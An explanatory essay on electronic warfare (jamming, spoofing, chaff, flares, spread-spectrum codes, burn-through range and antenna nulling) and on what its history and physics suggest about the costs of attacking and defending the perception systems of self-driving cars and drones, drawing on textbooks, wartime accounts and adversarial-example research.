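# What electronic warfare teaches about the cost of attacking and defending machine perception

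## What are jamming and spoofing, and how can the costs of attack and defence be compared?

Electronic warfare is the military contest over the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of radiation from radio waves through infrared to visible light. Armed forces use the spectrum to communicate, find targets and guide weapons, and each side tries to keep that use for itself and deny it to the other. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare* describes it as the first field of electronic security in which capable, motivated opponents developed attack and defence against each other over a long period. Machine perception, a much younger field, covers the sensors and software that a self-driving car or drone uses to build a description of its surroundings. Some of those sensors work on the same principles as military radar, and an outsider can interfere with them in related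 ways. It is an open question how much this interference costs and how much it costs to stop.

### Listening, attacking, protecting

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides electronic warfare into three parts, as the US military does. In electronic support, specialists collect and catalogue the emissions of radars and radios. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy to degrade an enemy's use of the spectrum. Electronic protection keeps one's own sensors and radio links working despite such an attack.

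Listening usually has to come first, because nobody can imitate a signal without knowing what it looks like. Listening also takes a lot of work. According to Bronk (2025), in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, after a reconnaissance aircraft records an unfamiliar radar, analysts must isolate the signal from a crowded spectrum, tentatively identify it and, ideally, match it to a particular system at a known location. The signal enters a threat library only after this analysis. Air forces use the library to program the warning equipment on their combat aircraft.

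The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), published by the Association of Old Crows, the field's professional association, gives frequency hopping as an example of protection. A radio jumps between frequencies in an order that only its own side knows, so a jammer must spread its power thinly across a wide band. Engineers call the advantage this code gives the receiver *processing gain*. A radar may also detect a jamming aircraft despite the jamming if the aircraft comes close enough, an effect known as *burn-through*.

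Jamming means sending energy into a sensor so that it cannot pick out the signal it needs. Running a vacuum cleaner next to someone on the telephone does this by accident. Some truck drivers jam GPS to cheat road tolls, and some company-car drivers do it to hide their location from their employers. According to Anderson, GPS jammers appeared in car magazines in 2007 for $700 and cost under $100 by 2020. The cheap ones typically have a range of five to ten metres.

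Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it treats as real. In a harmless example, a ringtone in a television drama makes viewers reach for their own phones. Similarly, a satellite-navigation receiver that picks up imitation satellite signals will report the wrong position. A jammed receiver tends to show that it has lost its signal, while a well-spoofed one appears to be working normally.

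A decoy is a physical object that a sensor mistakes for something else, or that draws a weapon away from its target. A scarecrow is an everyday example. Military aircraft drop chaff, thin strips of foil that reflect radar signals, and flares, which divert heat-seeking missiles.

*Sensor Security* (2022) traces spoofing to a weakness in the transducer, the part of a sensor that converts light, sound or pressure into an electrical signal. A transducer cannot distinguish a legitimate input from a fake, so it converts both. Unless a designer adds a check later in the system, the controller acts on the fake signal.

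### How a lidar, a radar and a camera measure the world

An active sensor, such as radar or lidar, sends out energy and measures the echo, while a passive sensor, such as a camera or the human eye, only receives. The designer of an active sensor controls the outgoing signal and can compare the echo with it, but an attacker can observe that signal. A passive sensor emits no signal for an attacker to observe, but it also has none to check its input against.

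A lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of laser light. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the relation, which in air comes to

$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $r$ is the distance, $c$ the speed of light and $\Delta t$ the time between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. A car 50 metres ahead returns the pulse after about a third of a microsecond. The lidar sweeps its beam across the scene, or lights the whole scene at once, and the echoes together form a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional scatter of dots lying on the surfaces of things. The received power falls with the square of the distance, and eye-safety rules limit how far a designer can compensate with a stronger laser. Strong sunlight and other lidars can interfere even when nobody intends harm.

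Radar also times echoes, but of radio waves. According to *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023), most radars on autonomous vehicles send *chirps*, waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo arrives, the frequency of the outgoing wave has risen further, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Changes in the echo from one chirp to the next give the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, and small differences in arrival time across a row of antennas give its direction. Direction is radar's weak point, since the newer radars in the paper's comparison resolve about one degree, while a spinning lidar resolves a tenth of a degree. At 100 metres, those angles span roughly 1.7 metres and 17 centimetres. But radar waves a few millimetres long pass through fog and dust with little scattering.

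A camera records the light that reaches it. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes how a lens focuses the light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, each of which turns brightness into a voltage and then into a number that becomes one pixel. A mosaic of coloured filters over the grid lets each cell measure one colour, and a processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring cells. The image is rich in pattern and colour, which makes cameras good for recognising objects. It contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer it.

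### From measurement to action

In the usual design, the data then pass through a chain of programs. The first is a *detector*, commonly a neural network trained on many labelled examples. For a camera image, it produces a list of boxes, each with a category such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A *tracker* links the boxes from one image to the next, estimates how each object is moving, and can keep tracking an object through a few images in which the detector missed it. A *planner* uses the tracked objects and a forecast of where they will go to choose a path and a speed. A controller converts the plan into steering and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, point out that every stage relies on the previous stage's output being correct.

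The stages also run at different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose detector processes about 30 images a second, while its path planner updates about 10 times a second and its flight controller about 200. At those rates, roughly three images arrive for every new plan, so an error in only one of them may never affect the drone's flight. The textbook also describes a shift towards *end-to-end* systems, in which one trained model maps sensor data directly to actions. These systems still detect, track and plan, but the boundaries between those functions are less distinct.

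Trained models are vulnerable to a kind of attack that has no close equivalent in classical jamming. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer, such as a printed pattern on a stop sign that causes a detector to miss the sign. The camera records the pattern accurately, and the error arises in the model.

Jamming, spoofing and adversarial examples are methods, while the terms *injection attack* and *removal attack* describe results. An injection attack makes a perception system report an object that is not there, and a removal attack makes it miss an object that is there. More than one method can produce either result. For example, researchers have injected phantom obstacles by spoofing lidars, and phantom traffic signs with printed posters.

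### Three levels of success

An attack can succeed at three levels. It can corrupt the sensor reading, so that the point cloud or image includes something false or omits something real. It can make the detector output a wrong list of objects. It can also change the vehicle's behaviour, so that the car brakes for nothing or drives through a stop sign. An attack that succeeds at one level may fail at the next, and success rates can differ greatly between levels.

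Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured that gap for stickers meant to hide stop signs. They printed signs carrying patterns from earlier research, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign. They then used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, planner and controller, running the simulation ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The best attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign.

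This happened because in every case the tracker had picked up the sign before the car reached the distance at which it had to brake. For one of the attacks, that distance was about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images. The stickers were most effective at distances where detection no longer mattered or where the detector would have struggled anyway. This doesn't prove that cars are safe from stickers, because redesigning the attack around the car's braking behaviour, rather than the detector alone, raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

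*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) identified another reason for the gap in later tests on production cars. Sign-hiding attacks on four commercial models had an effect in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The paper found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system might detect the sign, while a faking attack needs to succeed only once. If there were ten such moments and they were independent, which real ones are not, a hiding attack that worked 90% of the time at each moment would succeed overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A faking attack that worked only 10% of the time at each moment would succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, despite its lower detector-level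 success rate.

Later stages can dampen an error or amplify it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences and traced how errors move through cars, ground robots and drones. Many attacks fail because the error is too brief or too far from the vehicle to matter. But a tracker can turn an intermittent error into a steady one, and a program that forecasts motion can enlarge a small error in position. It is hard to predict which of these will happen. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a lack of research on why some attacks on models do not cause the whole system to fail.

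End-to-end systems complicate the scheme because they may have no separate list of objects to inspect, but researchers can still measure how they behave. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, scores them by driving performance, including traffic infractions.

### What "cheap to attack" can mean

Even with the level fixed, "cheap" has several meanings. The *entry cost* is what an attacker must spend before the first successful attack, including equipment, skilled labour and failed attempts. The *marginal cost* is what each further attack costs; defenders have marginal costs too, for each further unit they protect. The *cost-exchange ratio* compares the two sides:

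$$R = \frac{\text{defender's spending needed to cancel the attack}}{\text{attacker's spending on it}}$$

A ratio above one means that the defender has to spend more than the attacker. One side's spending can also drive up the other's. Anderson notes that stealth aircraft, which radar can detect only at short range, force the enemy to place radars closer together and so to buy many more of them. He also notes that jamming is often expensive because the jammer becomes a target, a cost that equipment prices alone don't include.

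Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on a car's perception costs $200,000 to develop in a laboratory and $50 each time it is repeated. The manufacturer can block it with a software update that costs $500,000 to write and almost nothing to distribute.

| Successful attacks | Attacker's total spending | Average per attack | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 |
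| 1,000 | about $250,000 | about $250 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | about $700,000 | about $70 | 0.7 |

The attack's entry cost is too high for a vandal, but its marginal cost is low, so a group that has already paid for the laboratory work has little financial reason to stop. The cost-exchange ratio moves in the defender's favour as the attacks multiply, because the attacker pays for each one while the manufacturer pays once for an update. If the remedy were a new part for every car, the defender's cost would grow with the size of the fleet and the ratio could look very different. The entry cost could also fall sharply once somebody publishes the method or sells the equipment ready-made.

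If the 1,000 attacks in the table all fooled the detector but only one in twenty changed what the car did, the average cost of a success would rise from about $250 to about $5,000, with the same equipment and skill. The original stop-sign stickers in the 2023 simulation had no successes at the level of the vehicle, so their average cost per success can't be calculated.

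## When does physics favour the jammer, and when the sensor?

A radar pulse has to travel to the target and back, while a jammer's signal travels only one way. At long range, this lets a small transmitter hide an aircraft from a very powerful radar. The jammer's advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches, and designers of radars and radio links have found several ways to reduce it further.

Engineers state the relations in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure of the ratio between two powers:

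$$\text{ratio in dB} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_1}{P_2}$$

Ten decibels is a factor of 10, and 30 dB is a factor of 1,000. Doubling power adds about 3 dB, and quadrupling it adds about 6 dB.

### Why an echo fades faster than a jammer's signal

Take an aircraft that carries its own jammer, at a distance $R$ from a radar. The radar transmits a power $P_t$ through an antenna that concentrates it towards the aircraft by a factor $G_t$, the antenna's gain. By the time the pulse arrives, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi R^2$. The aircraft reflects part of it, and its radar cross-section $\sigma$, measured in square metres, expresses how strongly. The echo then spreads over a second sphere on the way back. If the radar's antenna collects power over an area $A$, the echo it receives is

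$$S = \frac{P_t G_t}{4\pi R^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{4\pi R^2}\cdot A$$

The jammer transmits a power $P_j$ through an antenna with gain $G_j$, and its signal spreads only once:

$$J = \frac{P_j G_j}{4\pi R^2}\cdot A$$

The echo therefore falls with the fourth power of distance and the jamming with the square. Dividing one by the other gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{4\pi R^2\,P_j G_j}{P_t G_t\,\sigma}$$

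The collecting area cancels because both signals enter through the same antenna. The formula assumes that all the jammer's power falls within the band the radar receives. Any power outside that band is wasted.

A jammer usually has to be somewhat stronger than the echo to hide it. If $(J/S)_{\min}$ is the lowest ratio at which the jamming still works, then setting $J/S$ equal to it and solving for $R$ gives the burn-through range:

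$$R_{bt} = \sqrt{\frac{P_t G_t\,\sigma}{4\pi P_j G_j}\left(\frac{J}{S}\right)_{\min}}$$

The engineering handbook chapter *Burn-Through / Crossover Range* works through an example with a 100-kilowatt radar and a 100-watt jammer on an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 18 square metres. The radar's antenna concentrates its power about 16,000 times and the jammer's only four times, so the radar sends about four million times as much power towards the jammer as the jammer sends back. Even so, the jamming is as strong as the echo at the radar when the aircraft is 2.4 kilometres away. The chapter assumes that jamming must be four times as strong as the echo to work, so by the formula the jammer hides the aircraft at any distance beyond about 4.8 kilometres, the burn-through range.

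| Distance | Echo (19.1 km = 1) | Jamming (19.1 km = 1) | Jamming-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1 km | 1 | 1 | 18 dB (64 times) |
| 9.6 km | 16 | 4 | 12 dB (16 times) |
| 4.8 km | 256 | 16 | 6 dB (4 times) |
| 2.4 km | 4,096 | 64 | 0 dB (equal) |

Each time the distance halves, the echo grows sixteenfold and the jamming fourfold, so the radar gains a factor of four, or 6 dB.

The formula also shows that the radar needs four times the power to double the burn-through range, and the jammer needs four times the power to halve it. In the example, the radar would have to go from 100 to 400 kilowatts, but the jammer only from 100 to 400 watts.

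Either side can also change the burn-through range without adding power. The U.S. Air Force Academy course reading *Electromagnetic Attack* says that a modern radar that separates moving targets by their speed can tolerate jamming about 10 dB stronger than the echo. The radar in the example would then see the aircraft at about 7.6 kilometres instead of 4.8. The aircraft's designer can reduce the range by making the aircraft stealthier. Cutting its radar cross-section to a tenth reduces the burn-through range to about a third, so stealth and jamming reinforce each other.

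A stand-off jammer stays at a safe distance while other aircraft approach the radar. Its signal at the radar stays about constant, while the echo from an approaching aircraft gains the full 12 dB each time the distance halves. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy, such a jammer must also enter through the antenna's side lobes, the directions in which it is much less sensitive. The jammer therefore needs far more power than one on the target, but its crew takes less risk.

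Radio links don't have the radar's handicap, because the wanted signal, like the jamming, travels only one way. *Communication Warfare* (Torrieri, 1978), a US Army report, shows that in free space the signal-to-jamming ratio depends on the square of $D_J/D_T$, where $D_J$ and $D_T$ are the receiver's distances from the jammer and the wanted transmitter. Near the ground, where terrain and the Earth's curvature weaken signals, the dependence can rise to the fourth power or more. Two soldiers with radios can usually restore contact by moving closer together. A satellite-navigation receiver can't do this, since its transmitters are about 20,000 kilometres away, while a jammer may be only 10 kilometres away. This difference in distance alone gives the jammer an advantage of about 66 dB.

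### Spreading a signal with a code

An ordinary radio link puts all its energy into a narrow band, and a jammer can concentrate its power on the same band. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* explains that encryption doesn't prevent this, because a jammer can block the channel without reading the message. Torrieri found that encryption usually makes a link easier to jam, because with many ciphers one wrongly received bit corrupts several others when the receiver decrypts the message.

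Spread spectrum protects a signal by spreading it over a far wider band than the message needs, using a code that the receiver also has. In the *direct-sequence* form, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast sequence of plus and minus ones, called chips. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence and adds up the results.

Suppose the sequence for one bit is $+1, -1, -1, +1$. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence and adds the results. The wanted signal contributes $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$, while a jammer sending a steady signal of strength 3 contributes $3 - 3 - 3 + 3 = 0$. Real jamming seldom cancels completely, but a signal unrelated to the code tends to average out while the wanted signal accumulates. In terms of frequency, the multiplication returns the wanted signal to a narrow band and spreads the jamming across a wide one, so a filter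 can remove most of the jamming.

The *processing gain* measures this advantage:

$$G_p = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{bandwidth of the spread signal}}{\text{bandwidth of the message}}$$

For direct sequence, the ratio equals the number of chips per bit, so 1,000 chips per bit give 30 dB. In a classroom demonstration by the U.S. Air Force Academy, a jammer 12 dB stronger than the signal disabled a narrowband link. A code with 64 chips per bit, which gives about 18 dB, brought the error rate back to nearly zero. For a given bandwidth, the gain is largest for links with low data rates. *Electronic and Information Warfare* gives the example of a link that carries 100 bits a second over a 10 megahertz band and has a gain of 50 dB. A link carrying a thousand times as much data in the same band would have a gain of only 20 dB.

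The other form of spread spectrum is *frequency hopping*, in which the radio switches between channels in an order set by the code. A jammer that stays on one of $n$ channels interferes only $1/n$ of the time, according to the ITU's *The Use of Spread Spectrum Techniques* (1994), a recommendation from the United Nations telecommunications agency. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to the message, can repair the damage, and a more advanced radio can avoid the affected channels. Both forms resist jamming equally well in theory. According to Anderson's chapter, direct sequence in practice uses power about twice as efficiently and is harder to locate, while hopping gives much more protection for equipment of the same complexity.

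### How strong a jammer the receiver can tolerate

Some of the processing gain goes to waste in imperfect equipment, and the receiver still needs its signal to stand clearly above whatever interference remains. The textbook *EW 102* subtracts both to get the *jamming margin*:

$$M_J = G_p - L - \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{required}}$$

Here $L$ stands for the losses and $\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{required}}$ for the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver needs after it has removed the code, all in decibels. With a processing gain of 30 dB, losses of 3 dB and a required ratio of 10 dB,

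$$M_J = 30 - 3 - 10 = 17\ \text{dB}$$

and since $10^{1.7}$ is about 50, the receiver works until the jamming is about 50 times as strong as its signal. Without the code, the same receiver would have a margin of −13 dB, so a jammer with a twentieth of the signal's strength would stop it.

The losses can decide the outcome. In a similar example from the U.S. Air Force Academy, a 30 dB gain against a jammer 20 dB stronger than the signal leaves 10 dB, which the Academy counts as enough. With 3 dB of losses, only 7 dB would remain, and a receiver that needed 10 dB would fail.

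### Why a secret code changes the cost ratio

A jammer has a fixed amount of power, and its operator can choose only how to distribute it. The U.S. Air Force Academy describes three ways to do this. *Spot* jamming concentrates the power on one narrow band, which works well until the other side changes frequency. *Barrage* jamming covers the whole band at once, but covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in any one channel. *Swept-spot* jamming moves a concentrated signal across the band, so it affects each channel only part of the time.

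A jammer that doesn't know the code has to spread its power everywhere the signal might be, instead of concentrating it where the receiver is listening. At a processing gain of 30 dB, it needs about 1,000 times the power to have the same effect as on an unprotected link. The defender needs a wider band, somewhat more complex radios and a way to distribute the codes. Doubling the number of chips per bit forces the attacker to double the power, but adds little expense for the defender if the spectrum is available. In terms of the cost-exchange ratio, the code shifts the greater expense from the defender to the attacker.

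The code also makes the signal harder to find. Scholtz (1977), in *The Spread Spectrum Concept*, considers a link with a gain of 30 dB whose receiver recovers a signal 10 dB above the noise. At the antenna, before the receiver removes the code, the signal is 20 dB below the noise. An eavesdropper with an identical antenna but no code would struggle to tell that anyone was transmitting, and would need to get closer or use a better antenna. A jammer's operator who can't find the signal doesn't know when or where to send power.

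These savings have limits. Spectrum is scarce, and Scholtz describes spread-spectrum systems as extravagant users of it. Torrieri points out that widening the band doesn't help against an opponent who can increase total power in proportion. A modest share of bit errors makes a message useless, so attackers can often use their power more effectively by jamming only part of the band or concentrating the energy in short pulses. The defender can respond by shuffling the order of the bits before transmission. A pulse then damages a few bits in many words instead of destroying one word, and error correction can repair more of the damage. Shuffling adds some delay and computing but needs no extra transmitter power.

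### Cancelling a jammer by its direction

A jammer and the wanted transmitter usually lie in different directions, and GPS World's *Anti-jam technology* explains how a receiver can also use this difference to suppress jamming. A signal from one side reaches the nearest antenna in a group slightly before the others, so each antenna picks up the same wave at a slightly different point in its cycle. The electronics shift the waves relative to one another and add them. The signal from a given direction gets stronger if the shifts line up its waves, and largely disappears if they make the waves oppose each other. Engineers call the resulting blind spot a *null*. The method came from radar and can protect an existing satellite-navigation receiver without changing the receiver.

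An array with N antenna elements can form at most N − 1 nulls, according to *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026), so two elements can cancel one jammer and seven can cancel six. In principle, an attacker who adds a jammer in a new direction can force the defender to add an element, with its own amplifier and processing, to every protected vehicle. But the extra jammer affects only the vehicles within its range. Each null also blocks part of the sky, and a navigation receiver may lose a satellite there.

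Extra elements help even against a single jammer. In *Low-Cost GNSS Anti-Jamming Through 2-Bit Phase Shift Beamforming with Machine Learning*, Soner, Uzun and Aksoy (2026) studied a cheap array that could shift the phase of each element's signal by only four fixed amounts. In simulation, they searched every combination of shifts for the best compromise between suppressing the jammer and keeping the satellite's signal.

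| Elements | Jammer suppressed by | Satellite signal weakened by | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.8 dB | 9.5 dB | 21.4 dB |
| 8 | 34.5 dB | 2.3 dB | 32.2 dB |
| 10 | 34.9 dB | 0.9 dB | 34.0 dB |

Going from four to eight elements improved the result by about 11 dB, mostly because the array lost less of the satellite's signal. Two more elements added less than 2 dB. The exhaustive search also became impractical, since its running time rose from about 3 milliseconds with four elements to 7.6 seconds with ten. A machine-learning method took about 19 milliseconds with ten elements and suppressed the jammer by 29.5 dB.

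The benefit was smaller in a laboratory test with a real receiver. Soner and colleagues emulated an eight-element array in software and exposed the receiver to one jammer 70 dB stronger than the satellite signals. Signal quality, measured as signal power relative to the noise in each hertz of bandwidth, was 37.6 dB-Hz without jamming. Under jamming, it fell to 9.3 dB-Hz without the array, close to the point where the receiver would lose the satellites, and to 20.8 dB-Hz with it. That 11.5 dB improvement could well keep a vehicle navigating. But the receiver stood still, and the emulation left out the imperfections of physical phase shifters, so a cheap array built from real parts would probably do worse.

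Nulling fails when the jammer and the wanted transmitter lie in nearly the same direction. Torrieri shows that a simple two-antenna canceller then removes the message along with the jamming. This matters less for satellite navigation, because the satellites are spread across the sky and most jammers are near the ground. Arrays are now common enough to be fitted to expendable weapons. Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* (2025) reported an eight-element array in the wreckage of a Russian Shahed attack drone near Poltava, and said earlier drones had carried up to 16 elements. Militarnyi interpreted the new version as a response to Ukraine's growing number of jammers.

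### When the code doesn't help

Processing gain helps a receiver reject signals unrelated to its code. A repeater gets around this by recording the signal and retransmitting it, code included, so the attacker doesn't need to work out the code. Anderson's chapter describes the satellite-navigation version, *meaconing*, in which an attacker picks up the signals at one place and retransmits them at another. Receivers near the second place then report that they are at the first.

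The copy arrives late, however, which helps the receiver reject it. Scholtz calculated that with a well-chosen direct-sequence code, a copy that is one or more whole chips late looks almost unrelated to the original. A receiver that has already locked on to the genuine signal can then suppress the copy by nearly the full processing gain. A hopping radio can leave the channel before the copy arrives, if it hops fast enough. Portable military sets that hop 50 to 500 times a second stay on each channel for at least 2 milliseconds. A radio wave travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a nearby jammer has time to detect each hop and follow it. At 10,000 hops a second, the wave travels only 30 kilometres per hop, and the jammer must also react within that interval.

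A radar can't easily reject copies of its signal, because the echo it looks for is also a delayed copy. A repeater on the target can return a convincing echo slightly late, making the radar place the target too far away. To make a target appear closer than the repeater, the attacker has to predict the radar's pulse and transmit before it arrives. An unpredictable signal prevents this, which is one reason for interest in coded pulses for lidar and car radar.

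Many codes are predictable. Scholtz compares the code to a cryptographic key, but warns that an observer can work out the whole sequence from a short segment in several common families of codes. Torrieri notes that engineers often design codes to be easy to generate or synchronise, which doesn't make them secure. Civilian satellite navigation codes are public so that any receiver can use them. They give a processing gain against ordinary noise, but a spoofer knows them too.

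A secret code can also leak when an enemy captures a radio. The designers of Link 16, NATO's tactical data network, limited the damage by using two codes. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, all users share the code for hopping across a 255-megahertz band, but each circuit has its own direct-sequence code. An enemy who extracts a circuit's direct-sequence code from a captured radio can jam only a single 10-megahertz band.

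Finally, a jammer can be too strong. The 17 dB margin in the earlier example is a factor of about 50, so a jammer with the same power as the wanted transmitter uses it up by being seven times closer to the receiver, if received power falls with the square of distance. The ITU calls this the *near-far problem* and warns that it mainly affects direct sequence, because a strong narrowband transmitter spoils only a few of a hopping radio's channels. At still higher power, the first amplifier in the receiver may saturate. It then distorts the wanted signal before the receiver applies the code, and the processing gain no longer describes how well the receiver resists jamming.

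### Sensors that have no echo

Much of this does not apply to cameras. A camera sends out no pulse, so it has no echo that fades with the fourth power of distance and no signal for a repeater to copy. Sunlight reflected from a pedestrian and light from a dazzling lamp beside the pedestrian both travel one way to the lens. Both weaken with the square of distance, so their ratio stays the same as the car approaches. The camera therefore lacks the radar's 6 dB gain for each halving of distance, but its image of the pedestrian gets larger, and parts of that image may lie outside the glare.

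A lidar shares some of this behaviour even though it is an active sensor. Its narrow beam usually lands entirely on one surface, so the echo weakens roughly with the square of distance rather than the fourth power. A light source on the target therefore gains no advantage as range increases, and the lidar has no automatic burn-through at short range.

The camera has no processing gain either, because daylight carries no code, but it separates light by direction very well. Its lens sends light from each direction to a different part of the sensor, whereas a radio receiver needs an array of antennas to separate signals this way. A lamp therefore mostly affects the part of the image where it appears, although strong light can scatter inside the lens and spread further.

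An attacker using light also needs a clear line of sight. Torrieri notes that obstacles block short wavelengths more easily than long ones. A radio jammer's signal can often pass through a hedge or a thin wall, and it can enter an antenna that points elsewhere through the antenna's side lobes. Light from behind a wall, or from behind a forward-facing camera, normally has no effect. The human eye is protected in the same way and, like a camera, uses no code.

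These relations describe attacks that send energy into a sensor. A false sign or printed pattern instead changes the scene in front of the camera. It reflects daylight like everything else there, so the attacker needs no transmitter and has no power budget that the defender could exhaust.

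## What did past jamming contests cost each side?

Physics determines how much power a jammer needs, but the cost to each side also depends on how the other side responds. Four contests give some idea of this: chaff against radar in the Second World War, flares against heat-seeking missiles, jammers against satellite navigation, and jammers against drones in Ukraine. This section calls the side whose sensor or radio link is under attack the defender, even if that sensor is in a missile. Most of the figures come from governments involved in these contests or companies that sell the equipment, so they are rough at best.

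### Chaff against German radar

A force of 746 British bombers began dropping chaff, or strips of foil, on its way to Hamburg in the early hours of 25 July 1943. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength resonates with the radar wave and returns a strong echo for its size. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), the US government's own account of its wartime jamming, says that several thousand strips, together weighing less than two ounces, returned the same echo as a bomber. The British lost 1.5% of their bombers that night, compared with 7.2% in a raid on the same city a year earlier.

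The German air force already knew that foil could do this. Its commander, Hermann Göring, had stopped the tests and the work on countermeasures in 1942 because he feared Britain would learn of the method.

After Hamburg, the night fighters gave up the system in which a ground controller used radar to steer one fighter towards one bomber. Controllers instead broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber stream, which the chaff cloud helped to reveal. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) reports that a new fighter radar followed, that it used a much lower frequency for which the existing chaff strips were the wrong length, and that Allied intelligence missed it for several months. British losses over Germany climbed to 6.3% in January 1944, so the advantage from chaff against the night fighters lasted about half a year.

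The anti-aircraft guns kept their radar, the Würzburg, and engineers tried to make it work through chaff. Chaff slows almost to a standstill soon after release, so one modification used the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency caused by motion, to pick out the fast-moving aircraft. Another let the operator listen for the flutter that propellers give to an echo. Both were in wide use by November 1943, four months after Hamburg, but heavy chaff still swamped the modified radars. A later version could supposedly follow an aircraft through chaff echoes 15 to 20 times as large as its own, but only about 125 radars had it when the war ended.

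American bombers began using an electronic jammer called Carpet in October 1943 and added chaff in December. The combination worked well because the German remedies for the two interfered with each other. As Price explains, a radar that changed frequency to escape Carpet needed careful readjustment before its chaff filter worked again.

Jamming radar was cheap. According to Price, the United States produced 30,000 tons of chaff and similar foil for $39 million, or about $1,300 a ton, and one widely used model of the Carpet jammer cost about $400 a unit. An officer in one bomber group said that each chaff-dropping aircraft carried 144 packages. If each package weighed three ounces, like the first type the Americans used, a full load cost less than $20. The bomber carrying it cost about $375,000.

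German improvements and larger raids increased spending on chaff. American bombers based in England dropped 40 tons of it in February 1944 and about 1,000 tons a month by October. At the average price, monthly spending rose from about $50,000 to $1.3 million, which was still less than the price of four bombers.

The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy valued Germany's 4,000 or so Würzburg-type radars and their trained crews at roughly $1 billion, but that is the value of what the jamming degraded and is little guide to what Germany spent countering it. The number of engineers is a more useful measure. About 4,000 Germans, roughly half the country's specialists in ultra-high frequencies, worked on anti-jamming devices, while about a tenth as many Americans worked on jamming. Measured in engineers, the cost-exchange ratio was about ten, and even then the Germans didn't cancel the attack.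 The German effort also delayed microwave radar, which would have escaped the existing jammers. These are estimates by the winning side, which in the same document credited the jamming with saving about 450 aircraft, worth twice what the programme against the guns had cost.

The guns were still dangerous, because their crews could aim by eye in clear weather. An American report of June 1945, which Price reprints, averaged estimates from German radar operators, engineers and generals. It concluded that radar-controlled guns kept about 25% of their normal effectiveness under strong jamming. The individual answers varied widely. Of fifteen operators, five said they could never track a target through the combined jamming, while one put the figure at 80% of the time. About 40% of American missions met heavy cloud, so the report put the guns' effectiveness in all weathers at

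$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$$

or 70% of normal. Eyesight, which neither foil nor radio noise could affect, kept the overall loss to 30%. When cloud and jamming together left the gunners with neither sense, they could only fire blindly into the bombers' path. At Hamburg on 25 October 1944, they fired 24,416 heavy shells and brought down one bomber.

The Allies recovered from the same attack much faster than Germany did, because the Americans already had their next radar in production while Germany was still repairing its old one. In early 1944, German foil and jamming disrupted the older American gun radars at the Anzio beachhead in Italy. Twenty microwave radars arrived soon afterwards, and the German measures had no effect on them.

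Price warns against applying the wartime results too widely. The German and Japanese radars were first-generation sets, whose designers knew little or nothing about the countermeasures they would face. The bombers also came in hundreds, and their weak jammers combined to act as a strong one. The designers of a sensor for ordinary traffic may well know as little about countermeasures, but attackers will seldom have so many jammers.

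### Flares against heat-seeking missiles

Deceiving a heat-seeking missile is the closest precedent for deceiving machine perception, because the missile has no operator on board to notice that a target looks wrong. Its seeker, a passive sensor, steers towards the infrared radiation from an aircraft's hot parts. Early seekers used a mechanically spun detector and could measure little about a source beyond its direction and brightness, so a burning flare could act as a decoy. *Electronic and Information Warfare* says that flares worked very well against this generation of seekers.

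Missile designers responded to flares with signal processing. A flare slows down sharply once it leaves the aircraft, so a seeker can reject a source whose speed or acceleration doesn't fit an aircraft. The wartime Doppler filter used the same difference in motion to reject chaff. A flare's signal is also stronger and steadier than a real target's. The seeker relies on these differences because it has no code by which to recognise its target.

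Checks of this kind can also reject a genuine target. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, the MiG-29 fighter could pull up and lose speed faster than some radar designers had thought possible, so its pilots used the manoeuvre to break a radar's lock. Stricter checks catch more decoys but also give real aircraft more ways to escape.

Aircraft designers then turned to attacking the seeker directly. Some infrared jammers pulse in a pattern that confuses the detector, but they are less common than radar jammers because infrared jamming is harder and depends on the particular seeker's features. Some aircraft now carry lasers that disable the seeker of an approaching missile. These systems have to find the missile and keep the laser pointed at it, which is much harder than releasing a flare.

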